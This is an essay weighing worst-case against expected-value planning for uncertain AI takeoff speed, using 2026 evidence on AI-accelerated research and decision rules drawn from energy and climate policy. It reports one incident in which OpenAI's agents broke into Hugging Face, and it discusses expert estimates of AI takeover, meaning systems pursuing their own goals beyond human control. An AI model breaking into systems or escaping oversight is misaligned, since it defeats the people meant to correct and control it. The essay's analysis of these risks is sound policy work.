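# Worst-case planning versus expected-value planning under uncertain AI takeoff speed

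## What is AI takeoff speed, and how uncertain is it?

AI takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers use the term when they ask how much time governments, companies and the public would have to react once AI can do most of the mental work that people do. Some expect a sudden takeoff, lasting days to months, while others expect a gradual one, lasting years or decades. Much of the literature uses "fast" or "hard" for a sudden takeoff and "slow" or "continuous" for a gradual one.

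Sudden and gradual takeoffs call for different preparations, and nobody has settled which is coming. A planner could weigh each case by its probability and divide resources accordingly, or could prepare for the sudden case whatever its probability, because it leaves the least room to correct mistakes. Which approach makes more sense depends partly on how good the evidence about takeoff speed is.

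Takeoff speed is separate from AI timelines, which concern how long it will be until transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI could reach human level in 2028 and then need twenty years to go far beyond it, or it could stall until 2060 and then cover the same distance in a month. People often confuse timelines with takeoff speed because evidence that AI speeds up AI research bears on both. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers both in a single model. It estimates a timeline of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks), and the time between those milestones indicates the takeoff speed.

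In a gradual takeoff, governments would face ordinary policy problems that kept getting bigger. Jobs would change sector by sector, some accidents would be small enough to learn from, and legislatures would have time to pass a law, see it fail and amend it. A sudden takeoff could happen within one budget year, so officials would have to manage with the powers and staff they already had. Short leads between rivals would also matter more. If progress ran at twelve times its usual pace, a laboratory three months ahead would have a lead equal to three years of ordinary progress.

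A gradual takeoff would give AI developers time to test each model before training its successor, and they could replace a failed safety method in the next generation. In a sudden takeoff, AI systems would write the code, run the experiments and propose new ones. By the time a six-week safety evaluation was finished, the company would already have replaced the model being tested.

### The loop and its brakes

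The usual argument for a sudden takeoff relies on a feedback loop in which AI systems do some of the work of AI research and help produce better AI systems. Those systems do more of the research and do it better, so the next improvement comes sooner. The statistician I. J. Good described something like this in 1966 and called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means a sharp speed-up in AI progress caused by AI doing AI research.

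The fullest recent case for a fast takeoff is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published in September 2026. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, automating the research could add the equivalent of millions more workers, and each better model would enlarge that workforce again. On this account, years of progress could take months or less.

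Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability also doubles the research workforce, and that the first doubling takes twelve months. If every doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years unless something else stopped them. If every doubling needs three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Returns diminish in both cases, but only in the second do they diminish faster than the workforce grows.

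Computing hardware also limits takeoff speed. AI research depends on experiments that need chips, so a million automated researchers sharing one company's chips would spend much of their time waiting. Large training runs also take time, however capable the researchers who design them. Tasks that resist automation are another limit. If AI did four fifths of a project instantly and left the last fifth at human pace, the project would go only five times faster. Current systems are much better at some research tasks than others. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November on how the company's own researchers use AI, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models.

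Physical experiments are the brake that Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, has worked out most carefully. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that claims about fast takeoff face a dilemma. In his model a researcher, human or machine, faces a pool of candidate ideas of which a share r would work. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the researcher goes straight to the best idea, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance of picking a good idea on any one try is therefore

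β + (1 − β)r.

The speed-up from greater intelligence is the figure for a brilliant researcher divided by the figure for an ordinary one. If β is 0.9 for the brilliant researcher and 0.1 for the ordinary one, the speed-up is about 1.7 when half the ideas work and about 4.8 when one in ten works. It stays below 9 however rare good ideas become.

Intelligence thus gives a large multiplier only in fields full of bad ideas, and even there each test takes time to run. Luuk ran simulations in which a physical test took a hundred times as long as a digital one. An agent that always chose the best available idea took 902 units of time to make every discovery open to it in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

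This argument seems right about physical laboratory research but less relevant to AI research. The model holds the time per test constant, which rules out a researcher clever enough to invent quicker tests. More importantly, most AI research happens on computers, and Luuk grants that purely digital fields allow much faster trial and error. Slow physical tests would limit what a superintelligent system could do in the world, such as developing new weapons, more than they would slow the research loop that produces the system. Luuk counts a takeoff of minutes to a couple of weeks as fast and one of months to years as slow. This follows the older literature, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a fast takeoff as lasting "minutes, hours, or days". Luuk would therefore call a three-month takeoff slow, though few governments would experience it that way.

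### The evidence at the end of 2026

For decades, the debate over AI takeoff speed was about hypothetical machines. In 2026, the leading companies began to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research, and the results conflict.

GovAI's paper drew on early evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported that by August AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The paper's many authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argued that an intelligence explosion is a real possibility and would leave little time to adjust. But they called it far from certain, as Olson (2026) reported for Axios in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, and named computing constraints,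 tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs as things that could prevent it.

The most influential measurement came on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their conclusions at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not explain it. They saw no significant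 bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, but they held this view loosely, and their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

The doubling rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. On that index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress in 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress beyond the present trend. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest model made them up to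 twelve times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if accurate, those guesses would be consistent with a twofold gain for the company, because one person's faster work is soon limited by whatever has not sped up.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions mean that the best public evidence for an accelerating loop depends on trusting four people's judgement.

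OpenAI's more detailed figures suggest a milder acceleration. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Despite this rapid progress, the company describes humans as central to the research, and its measured rate of improvement barely changed. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025, while the research group Epoch AI put the general trend since late 2024 at 14. The two series are not strictly comparable, but the ratio between them is about 1.2, well below 2.

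Part of the recent speed-up may also have a cause other than the feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method like this can raise the pace once without making each later improvement arrive sooner. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues that benchmarks mislead forecasters because test designers favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. On his reading of data from inside OpenAI and Google, the length of task that AI can reliably finish in real work is much shorter than the influential forecasts imply, and the gap is widening. He used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not released any of comparable detail, so his argument does not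 cover the one company where METR found the large effect.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within weeks of the METR report. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system able to take over AI research, from around 2030 to 2027. In a later post, Mowshowitz quotes the group's new position that all its forecasters expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and that they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Together, these timelines also imply a takeoff speed, since in a large share of the futures they consider, AI would go from taking over research to outperforming top experts in general within about a year. Mowshowitz also expects rapid acceleration, but he puts the chance of reaching the 2027 milestone somewhat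 below 50% and worries that some people have begun to treat a possibility as the baseline.

Paul Christiano's warning drew more attention, partly because for years he had been the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, led safety work at the US government's AI centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though his views on this subject are his own. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. He expected weaker AI to have transformed the economy by the time very strong AI appeared. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy grows at roughly 3%, so if superintelligence came in 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as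 fast by his definition.

Christiano now treats something close to that as a serious prospect. In three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he described a high risk of AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reproduces the host's summary of a podcast from the same month. According to that summary, Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz remarks that Christiano might have described much the same mechanics of the danger in 2016, but the timing has changed.

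Christiano based much of his argument on mathematics, where he said AI had produced more advances during October than the whole previous decade had. He asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he acknowledged machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. This difference has some importance because a mathematician can often check a proof with little computing power, whereas the only way to find out whether a new training method works may be to use computing power to try it. He countered by pointing to the money and attention that companies devote to automating their own research.

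La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) sets his September estimate, a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years, beside his November remark about a coin flip. The coin flip applies to a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, and he hopes the risk will be much lower, so the figures do not show a jump from 15% to 50%.

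Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the small circle that worries about such risks still think the extreme ones are more likely a few years away than a few months. Critics who take AI seriously add that recent gains came with enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

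Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from deep uncertainty, where nobody can give probabilities that others would accept. An insurer covering a million cars faces risk, because it can predict within a small margin how many will crash next year. Deep uncertainty is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921.

Takeoff speed looks much more like deep uncertainty. No earlier takeoff exists to count. Christiano, who offers numbers freely, told his audience that they rest on no quantitative model or reference class (a set of similar past events), and that any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion". The figures also shift in a way that an insurer's do not. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous one had. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines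 Update* (2026), the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hardly changed anything, and then a single report moved Lifland's date for the superhuman researcher by about three years. These careful forecasters were right to respond to evidence, but estimates that one report can shift so far are a poor basis for committing a national budget.

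The odds also depend on human decisions. Christiano's estimate of even odds assumes an all-out race, and the AI Futures dates assume that nobody slows down on purpose. A widely believed forecast of sudden takeoff could change the odds by changing what companies and governments do about AI.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide, but it excludes a world in which AI contributes nothing to Anthropic's research, so we are not totally ignorant. Some decision theorists would also reject the distinction between deep and ordinary uncertainty, because they think a rational person always has some probability in mind, however rough, and reveals it through their choices. On that view, "deep uncertainty" describes a disagreement between people, each of whom could still calculate expected value privately. But a government or foundation has to justify its plan to others, and it has no estimate of takeoff speed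 that they would accept.

Preparing for a sudden takeoff means doing in advance whatever there would be no time to do once it began. A laboratory would guard its model weights, the files that contain a trained system, against theft, and would build and rehearse a way to halt a training run. A government would decide beforehand who can order such a halt and would write emergency plans, as GovAI recommends. Safety researchers would favour methods that could work on the next model over theories that might mature in fifteen years. All of this takes money, skilled people and officials' attention, which in a gradual takeoff would be better spent on other things, such as regulators who learn a sector well, help for workers who lose their jobs, and slow basic research. OpenAI's records show a small example of this tradeoff. Its documented work on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what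 people intend) rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Some of the increase came from new hires, and the rest came from researchers who left other work.

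## What do expected value, maximin and minimax regret each recommend?

A planner has to divide a budget even when people disagree about the odds of a sudden takeoff. Three well-known rules from decision theory can each favour a different plan for the same problem. Expected value recommends the plan with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability. Maximin recommends the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret considers how far each plan could fall short of the best plan for whatever happens, and recommends the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

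All the rules address the same problem, which Dominitz and Manski (2025) state in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Their paper is about whether AI could outdo people at reasoning from incomplete data, but the framework is standard. A decision maker has a set C of available actions and a list S of possible states of the world, and she doesn't know which state is the true one. A number w(c, s) measures how well things turn out if she takes action c and the true state is s. If she knew the state, she would take the action with the highest number. Since she doesn't, she needs a way to reduce each action's numbers to one.

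For a planner preparing for advanced AI, the actions are plans and the states are takeoff speeds. Suppose there are two states, sudden and gradual, and three plans. The sudden-first plan spends most of the money on work that has to happen before a sudden takeoff begins. The gradual-first plan spends most of it on slower work, such as training regulators, and the mixed plan splits the money between the two. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

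| Plan | Score if takeoff is sudden | Score if takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden-first | 30 | 50 |
| Gradual-first | 10 | 80 |
| Mixed | 25 | 70 |

Every plan does worse in a sudden takeoff, because there is less time to correct mistakes.

### Discarding dominated plans

Before applying any rule, the planner should discard dominated plans. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For example, a fourth plan that scored 20 in a sudden takeoff and 60 in a gradual one would do worse than the mixed plan in both, so the planner could drop it without estimating the odds. Dominitz and Manski say that almost all researchers accept this step, provided that finding the dominated plans uses no resources. None of the three plans in the table dominates another.

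This step matters more for maximin than for the other rules. Maximin alone would rank sudden-first equal to a plan scoring 30 and 40, because both have a worst score of 30, even though sudden-first scores ten points higher in a gradual takeoff.

Which plans count as dominated depends on the list of states the planner draws up before she starts. If she feels certain that a sudden takeoff cannot happen and leaves it off, gradual-first dominates the other two plans. Dominitz and Manski call a strong belief without a credible foundation "incredible certitude". The opposite error is to list far more states than the evidence supports, which leads her to keep plans that a better-informed planner would reject. Both errors affect all three rules. The evidence on takeoff speed is far from settling whether the fastest takeoff on the list should take weeks or hours.

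### The three rules

Expected value is the oldest rule and comes from the early mathematics of gambling. The planner gives each state a probability p(s) and picks the plan with the highest value of

the sum, over every state s, of p(s) × w(c, s).

If p is the probability of a sudden takeoff, the expected value is 50 − 20p for sudden-first, 80 − 70p for gradual-first and 70 − 45p for mixed. Gradual-first has the highest expected value when p is below 40%, mixed when p is between 40% and 80%, and sudden-first when p is above 80%. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of maximising expected value in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions, which many people find reasonable, acts as if maximising expected value under some set of probabilities, with outcomes measured by how much that person values them.

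Maximin drops the probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in a book of 1950, and it picks the plan that achieves

max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ].

The worst scores are 30 for sudden-first, 10 for gradual-first and 25 for mixed, so maximin picks sudden-first. Every plan here does worse in a sudden takeoff, so someone certain of a sudden takeoff would also choose sudden-first.

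Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Wald's book, because he thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst states. A plan's regret in a state is the best score that any available plan gets there, minus the plan's own score. The rule picks the plan that achieves

min over c of { max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ] },

where d runs over all the available plans. In a sudden takeoff the best score is 30, so the mixed plan's regret is 5. In a gradual one the best is 80, and its regret is 10. No other plan has a largest regret as small as that.

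| Plan | Worst score | Regret if sudden | Regret if gradual | Largest regret | Expected score at 20% sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden-first | **30** | 0 | 30 | 30 | 46 |
| Gradual-first | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | **66** |
| Mixed | 25 | 5 | 10 | **10** | 61 |

Dominitz and Manski consider all three rules reasonable and do not claim that any is more intelligent than the others, but they find minimax regret appealing because it limits how far a choice can fall below the best one. In the example, a planner who picks mixed is never more than 10 points below the highest expected score, whatever the true probability of a sudden takeoff. The gap is 10 points if a sudden takeoff is impossible, zero if its probability is between 40% and 80%, and 5 points if it is certain. Gradual-first could fall short by 20 points and sudden-first by 30. Mixed's smaller maximum shortfall is a good reason for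 a planner with no agreed odds to take minimax regret seriously.

### What maximin leaves out

If the chance of a sudden takeoff were one in a thousand, maximin would still choose sudden-first, even though its expected score would be about 50, compared with about 80 for gradual-first. Maximin also ignores every outcome except each plan's worst. If the mixed plan's score in a gradual takeoff rose from 70 to 100, maximin would still choose sudden-first, because sudden-first scores five points more than the mixed plan in a sudden takeoff.

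In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, a paper on infrastructure planning, Anderson and Zachary (2022) consider a disaster scenario in which every option does badly. That scenario then determines what a worst-case rule recommends, even if the choice hardly matters there. For example, we can add a third state, a takeoff so fast that preparation barely helps, in which sudden-first scores 2, gradual-first 3 and mixed 1. Maximin now switches to gradual-first, because 3 is the highest worst score. A one-point advantage in the new state has outweighed a twenty-point disadvantage in a sudden takeoff. Minimax regret still recommends mixed, because regrets in the new state are at most 2. Worst-case planners are more likely to face this problem when they consider more extreme scenarios.

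To compare maximin and minimax regret more generally, Anderson and Zachary took problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, and gave each option a random cost between 0 and 1 in each scenario. Maximin, which chooses the option with the lowest worst-case cost, led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret to 0.329. Minimising expected cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would have averaged 0.325, so minimax regret did almost as well without using probabilities in this simple setting.

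Maximin is also a limiting case of expected value. A cautious planner may care more about the step from 10 to 20 than about the step from 80 to 90. Economists capture this by averaging a utility u(z) in place of the score z, for instance

u(z) = 1 − e^(−kz),

where a larger k means more caution. At a 20% chance of sudden takeoff, a planner with k = 0.01 picks gradual-first, one with k = 0.05 picks mixed and one with k = 0.1 picks sudden-first. As k grows without limit, the choice becomes the maximin one however small the chance of the worst state, provided it isn't zero. But caution on that scale is peculiar. The planner with k = 0.1 would trade a coin flip between 0 and 100 for a certain score of 7. Anyone who favours maximin probably needs a reason other than ordinary caution, and philosophers and lawyers have offered some.

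### The option that nobody picks

Minimax regret depends on which plans are compared, including plans that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a sudden-only plan, which spends everything on the sudden case and scores 60 there and 0 in a gradual takeoff. Maximin rules it out because of the zero. At a 20% chance of sudden takeoff, its expected score is 12, far below the others. Minimax regret also rules it out, since it could fall 80 points short of the best plan.

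Adding it to the list nevertheless changes the minimax-regret choice from mixed to sudden-first. The best score in a sudden takeoff is now 60 instead of 30, so every other plan's regret there rises by 30. The largest regrets become 30 for sudden-first, 50 for gradual-first and 35 for mixed.

If sudden-only is an option, gradual-first has the highest expected value when the probability of a sudden takeoff is below 40%, mixed does from 40% to about 67%, and sudden-only does above that. Sudden-first does not have the highest expected value at any probability.

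Economists call the principle that a new option should not change the choice unless the planner picks it the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimax regret violates this principle, and Anderson and Zachary prove that an interested party could exploit the violation. If an option is the single best one in some scenario, however badly it does elsewhere, someone can always design an extra option that makes the first one the minimax-regret choice without the extra option winning. For example, someone who favors gradual-first could propose a plan that scores 0 in a sudden takeoff and 100 in a gradual one. With that plan added to the original three, a planner using minimax regret would reject it and switch from mixed to gradual-first. If the firms or departments that want the money also write the options, they all have a reason to submit decoys.

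Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule combines regrets continuously, never rewards a larger regret, and never lets a third option reverse the preference between two others, then it is expected value under some set of probabilities. Avoiding such reversals while still using regrets therefore requires probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each plan against the median plan in a state instead of the best one. In the example, that version picks the mixed plan whether or not the sudden-only plan is included. An extreme decoy moves a median much less than it moves a maximum, though they do not prove that this change removes the problem entirely.

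One defence of minimax regret is that if the sudden-only plan is available, a planner who meets a sudden takeoff without it has passed up a score of 60, and it seems right for her regret to reflect that. The economist Jörg Stoye has also set out eight conditions that together imply minimax regret, including weaker versions of the independence principle. But the first defence works only for plans that a government could carry out. An enthusiast's score of 60 is poor evidence that a plan is feasible, so planners need to check the list of options before computing regrets.

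Maximin has a related problem. Suppose a government is considering two programmes, one to guard model weights and one to rehearse a shutdown. Each wastes 3 units if takeoff is gradual, and the lack of each costs 4 units if it is sudden. A department that considers one programme alone will fund it, because a worst case of 3 is better than a worst case of 4. A single committee that considers both will fund only one, because funding neither risks a loss of 8, funding both risks 6, and funding one risks 4. The example is adapted from Anderson and Zachary's, which uses two building projects. The amount of preparation shouldn't depend on how many committees there are, even if some people see the single committee's choice as sensible hedging. Expected value would fund both programmes if the chance of a sudden takeoff were above about 43% and neither if it were below.

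### Probabilities that nobody can defend

Expected value has none of these faults. At a 20% chance of sudden takeoff, it still recommends the gradual-first plan when the sudden-only plan is added. But a planner would struggle to justify to a finance ministry why the chance is 20% and not 45%, at which expected value recommends the mixed plan instead.

How much expected score a planner loses by using a wrong probability depends on how wrong it is. A planner who believes 35% picks gradual-first and one who believes 45% picks mixed, but at either figure the two plans differ by only 1.25 points of expected score, so the disagreement isn't worth arguing over. A planner who assumes 10% when the better figure is 80% loses 10 points, because gradual-first then has an expected score of 24 and either of the other plans has 34.

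Planners can use probabilities without settling on a single estimate. Anderson and Zachary recommend setting limits on the odds, or stating only that one scenario is less likely than another, and then choosing the plan with the best expected result under its least favourable odds within those limits. If everyone accepts that the chance of a sudden takeoff is between 10% and 30%, they can choose gradual-first without agreeing on a narrower range, because it has the highest expected score throughout. If the range is 30% to 60%, the least favourable odds for every plan are 60%, and the method picks mixed, which scores 43 there while the others score 38 each. With no limits, the method is the same as maximin. It seems a reasonable way to use evidence that excludes some possibilities but doesn't support an exact forecast, though planners would then have to argue about where to set the limits.

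### Least worst regret in British energy planning

Minimax regret has a long record in infrastructure planning, where it is usually called "least worst regret". Planners and researchers have proposed or used it for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities. It appeals to public bodies partly because they must look impartial when choosing between competing firms, and a fixed procedure with no subjective probabilities helps them do so.

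Each year, Britain's electricity system operator recommends how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. Minimax regret, also called least worst regret, takes into account both the risk of power cuts from too little capacity and the cost of too much. For the winter of 2019–20, the operator valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000. It considered five core scenarios and 14 variations, such as a severe winter. The least-worst-regret answer was 47.8 gigawatts.

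Anderson and Zachary re-examined the calculation and found that the answer depended only on the two most extreme of the 19 scenarios. The planners could have altered any of the other 17 without changing the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, a planner choosing n quantities along a continuous scale gets an answer that depends on at most n + 1 scenarios. Here the only quantity was total capacity, so two scenarios were enough.

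A government deciding what share of its AI budget to spend on preparing for a sudden takeoff is also choosing one quantity. If the same conditions hold, at most two takeoff scenarios would determine that share, probably the fastest and the slowest on the list. Whoever decides whether the fastest takeoff lasts three months or three days would then have more influence over the budget than anyone estimating how likely each scenario is. Planners using the rule would have to argue about which extreme scenarios belong on the list instead of about odds, and I see no reason to expect that to be easier.

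The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which now does this planning, has also relied on the rule for power lines. Its planners apply the rule to any proposed reinforcement that, in at least one scenario, would best be delivered as early as possible. But NESO came to doubt that such a risk-averse rule suited a period when it needs to build ahead of demand, according to *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, its page for a project on the new Centralised Strategic Network Plan.

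The operator commissioned a review, in which Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025, *CSNP*) recommended replacing the rule. The team, from the consultancy Frazer-Nash and the University of Edinburgh, included Zachary, so this is not a wholly independent second opinion. In a case with five possible reinforcements (32 combinations) and four scenarios, least worst regret selected building all five. When they raised the cost of that combination by £10 million (0.04%) in one scenario, the rule selected leaving one reinforcement out.

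Their preferred method, robust Bayesian analysis, calculates how often each plan has the lowest expected cost across many sets of probabilities. In the original case, building all five had the lowest expected cost under 99.4% of those sets. After the £10 million change, it did so under about 43%, and the four-reinforcement plan under 57%.

The comparison is a little unfair to least worst regret, because the new method also switched its first choice. The new method's advantage is that its figures of 57% and 43% show the planner a near tie. These figures are not the chance that a plan is right, since they depend on which sets of probabilities the analysts tried and how often.

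In the takeoff example, with every probability from 0 to 100% counted equally, the method shows that gradual-first and mixed each win over 40% of the range and sudden-first over 20%. It also shows that the mixed plan is within five points of the best plan at every probability from 20% up, which can't be seen from the win counts. That might be more useful to a planner than knowing which plan wins at her exact estimate.

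### A hundred climate models

Climate planners also lack agreed probabilities, and minimax regret has recently led to a much more cautious answer in climate policy than expected value. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published parts, combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, they computed the path of emissions cuts that would maximise expected welfare if that model were true. They then ran every path in every model and measured the regret in all 10,000 pairings.

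The minimax-regret path, the one with the smallest maximum regret, cut net emissions to zero by 2050, sooner than about 80% of the candidate paths. The path with the highest expected welfare, calculated with equal probability on every model, reached zero nearly thirty years later. The minimax-regret path was also stricter than the paths from close approximations of DICE2023 and GIVE, two models that economists often use to assess climate policy. Across the 100 possible worlds, its peak warming averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C, whereas some other paths reached 5°C in some worlds.

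The difference arises because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much produced, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as large. Most of the extreme regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so that losses compound. Economists disagree about whether it does, but minimax regret gives that possibility full weight as long as it is among the models considered.

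The thirty-year gap may overstate how much the choice of rule matters. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest average regret, and it too reached zero in 2050. With equal weights, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, because average regret is a constant minus average welfare. The expected-value choice among the 100 candidates was therefore also a fast path. The slower path came from a separate calculation that could choose any path, so part of the gap seems to come from the list of candidates.

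The list of possible worlds matters just as much. The researchers used five estimates of climate damage but only two sets of abatement costs, both from versions of one model, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Including a world where rapid cuts were extremely expensive would have raised the regret of the fast paths. A higher discount rate, which gives less weight to harm in the distant future, generally made the paths less strict but did not remove the lopsided regret. A different kind of rule, such as satisficing, which looks for plans that do well enough in every world, might rank the paths differently.

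Minimax regret does not always favour caution. Cai's (2025) review, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. In the takeoff example, minimax regret picks a compromise because over-preparing for a sudden takeoff can lose 30 points and under-preparing can lose 20. If sudden-first scored 60 instead of 30 in a sudden takeoff, under-preparing could lose 50, and minimax regret would pick sudden-first. Whether the climate result carries over therefore depends on how much preparation would help in a sudden takeoff.

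The recommendation also depends on whether the planner can change course. The paths in the climate study were fixed from the start, regardless of new information. A government that over-prepared for a sudden takeoff could move some of the money once a gradual one was clearly under way, so its regret would be smaller than in the table. A government in a sudden takeoff would have little chance to adjust. The climate study and Anderson and Zachary's analysis also assume that the planner's choices don't affect which scenario occurs. That may not hold for AI, since preparing for one kind of takeoff might make it more likely.

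Climate researchers could take their 100 models from published work. Nobody has a comparable set of models for how well different preparations would work at different takeoff speeds, so a planner would have to guess those scores to use any of the three rules. To use expected value, she would also have to guess the odds of each speed.

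## When is it reasonable to plan for the worst case?

Maximin lets even a very unlikely worst case decide the plan, so most of its defenders recommend it only under certain conditions. Much of the debate concerns the precautionary principle, a family of rules in law and environmental policy that allow or require action against serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein does not object to this version, since people sensibly buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. A government that accepted it could not refuse to protect model weights merely because nobody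 has proved that a sudden takeoff is coming, but it would still have to decide how much protection to buy.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require much more. Under the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, an activity should not go ahead while its potential harms are not fully understood. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. By that standard, an AI company would have to show that automating its research was safe before starting. Neither version helps a planner choose between the sudden-first and mixed plans. Maximin does, and some philosophers have used it to make the principle more precise.

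### Rawls and Gardiner

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to argue for his principles of a just society. He did not think it suited most decisions. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), Rawls found the rule plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the options she rejects. He thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held.

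In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a "core" precautionary principle on the same conditions. He argued that people should take precautions against the worst case when all of them hold. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or getting shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, most people would take the second option, because the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of getting shot. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

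Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crop example now looks badly out of date, which is a warning to anyone applying the principle to a new technology. Other critics doubt that precaution has a core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong.

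### Do the conditions hold for takeoff speed?

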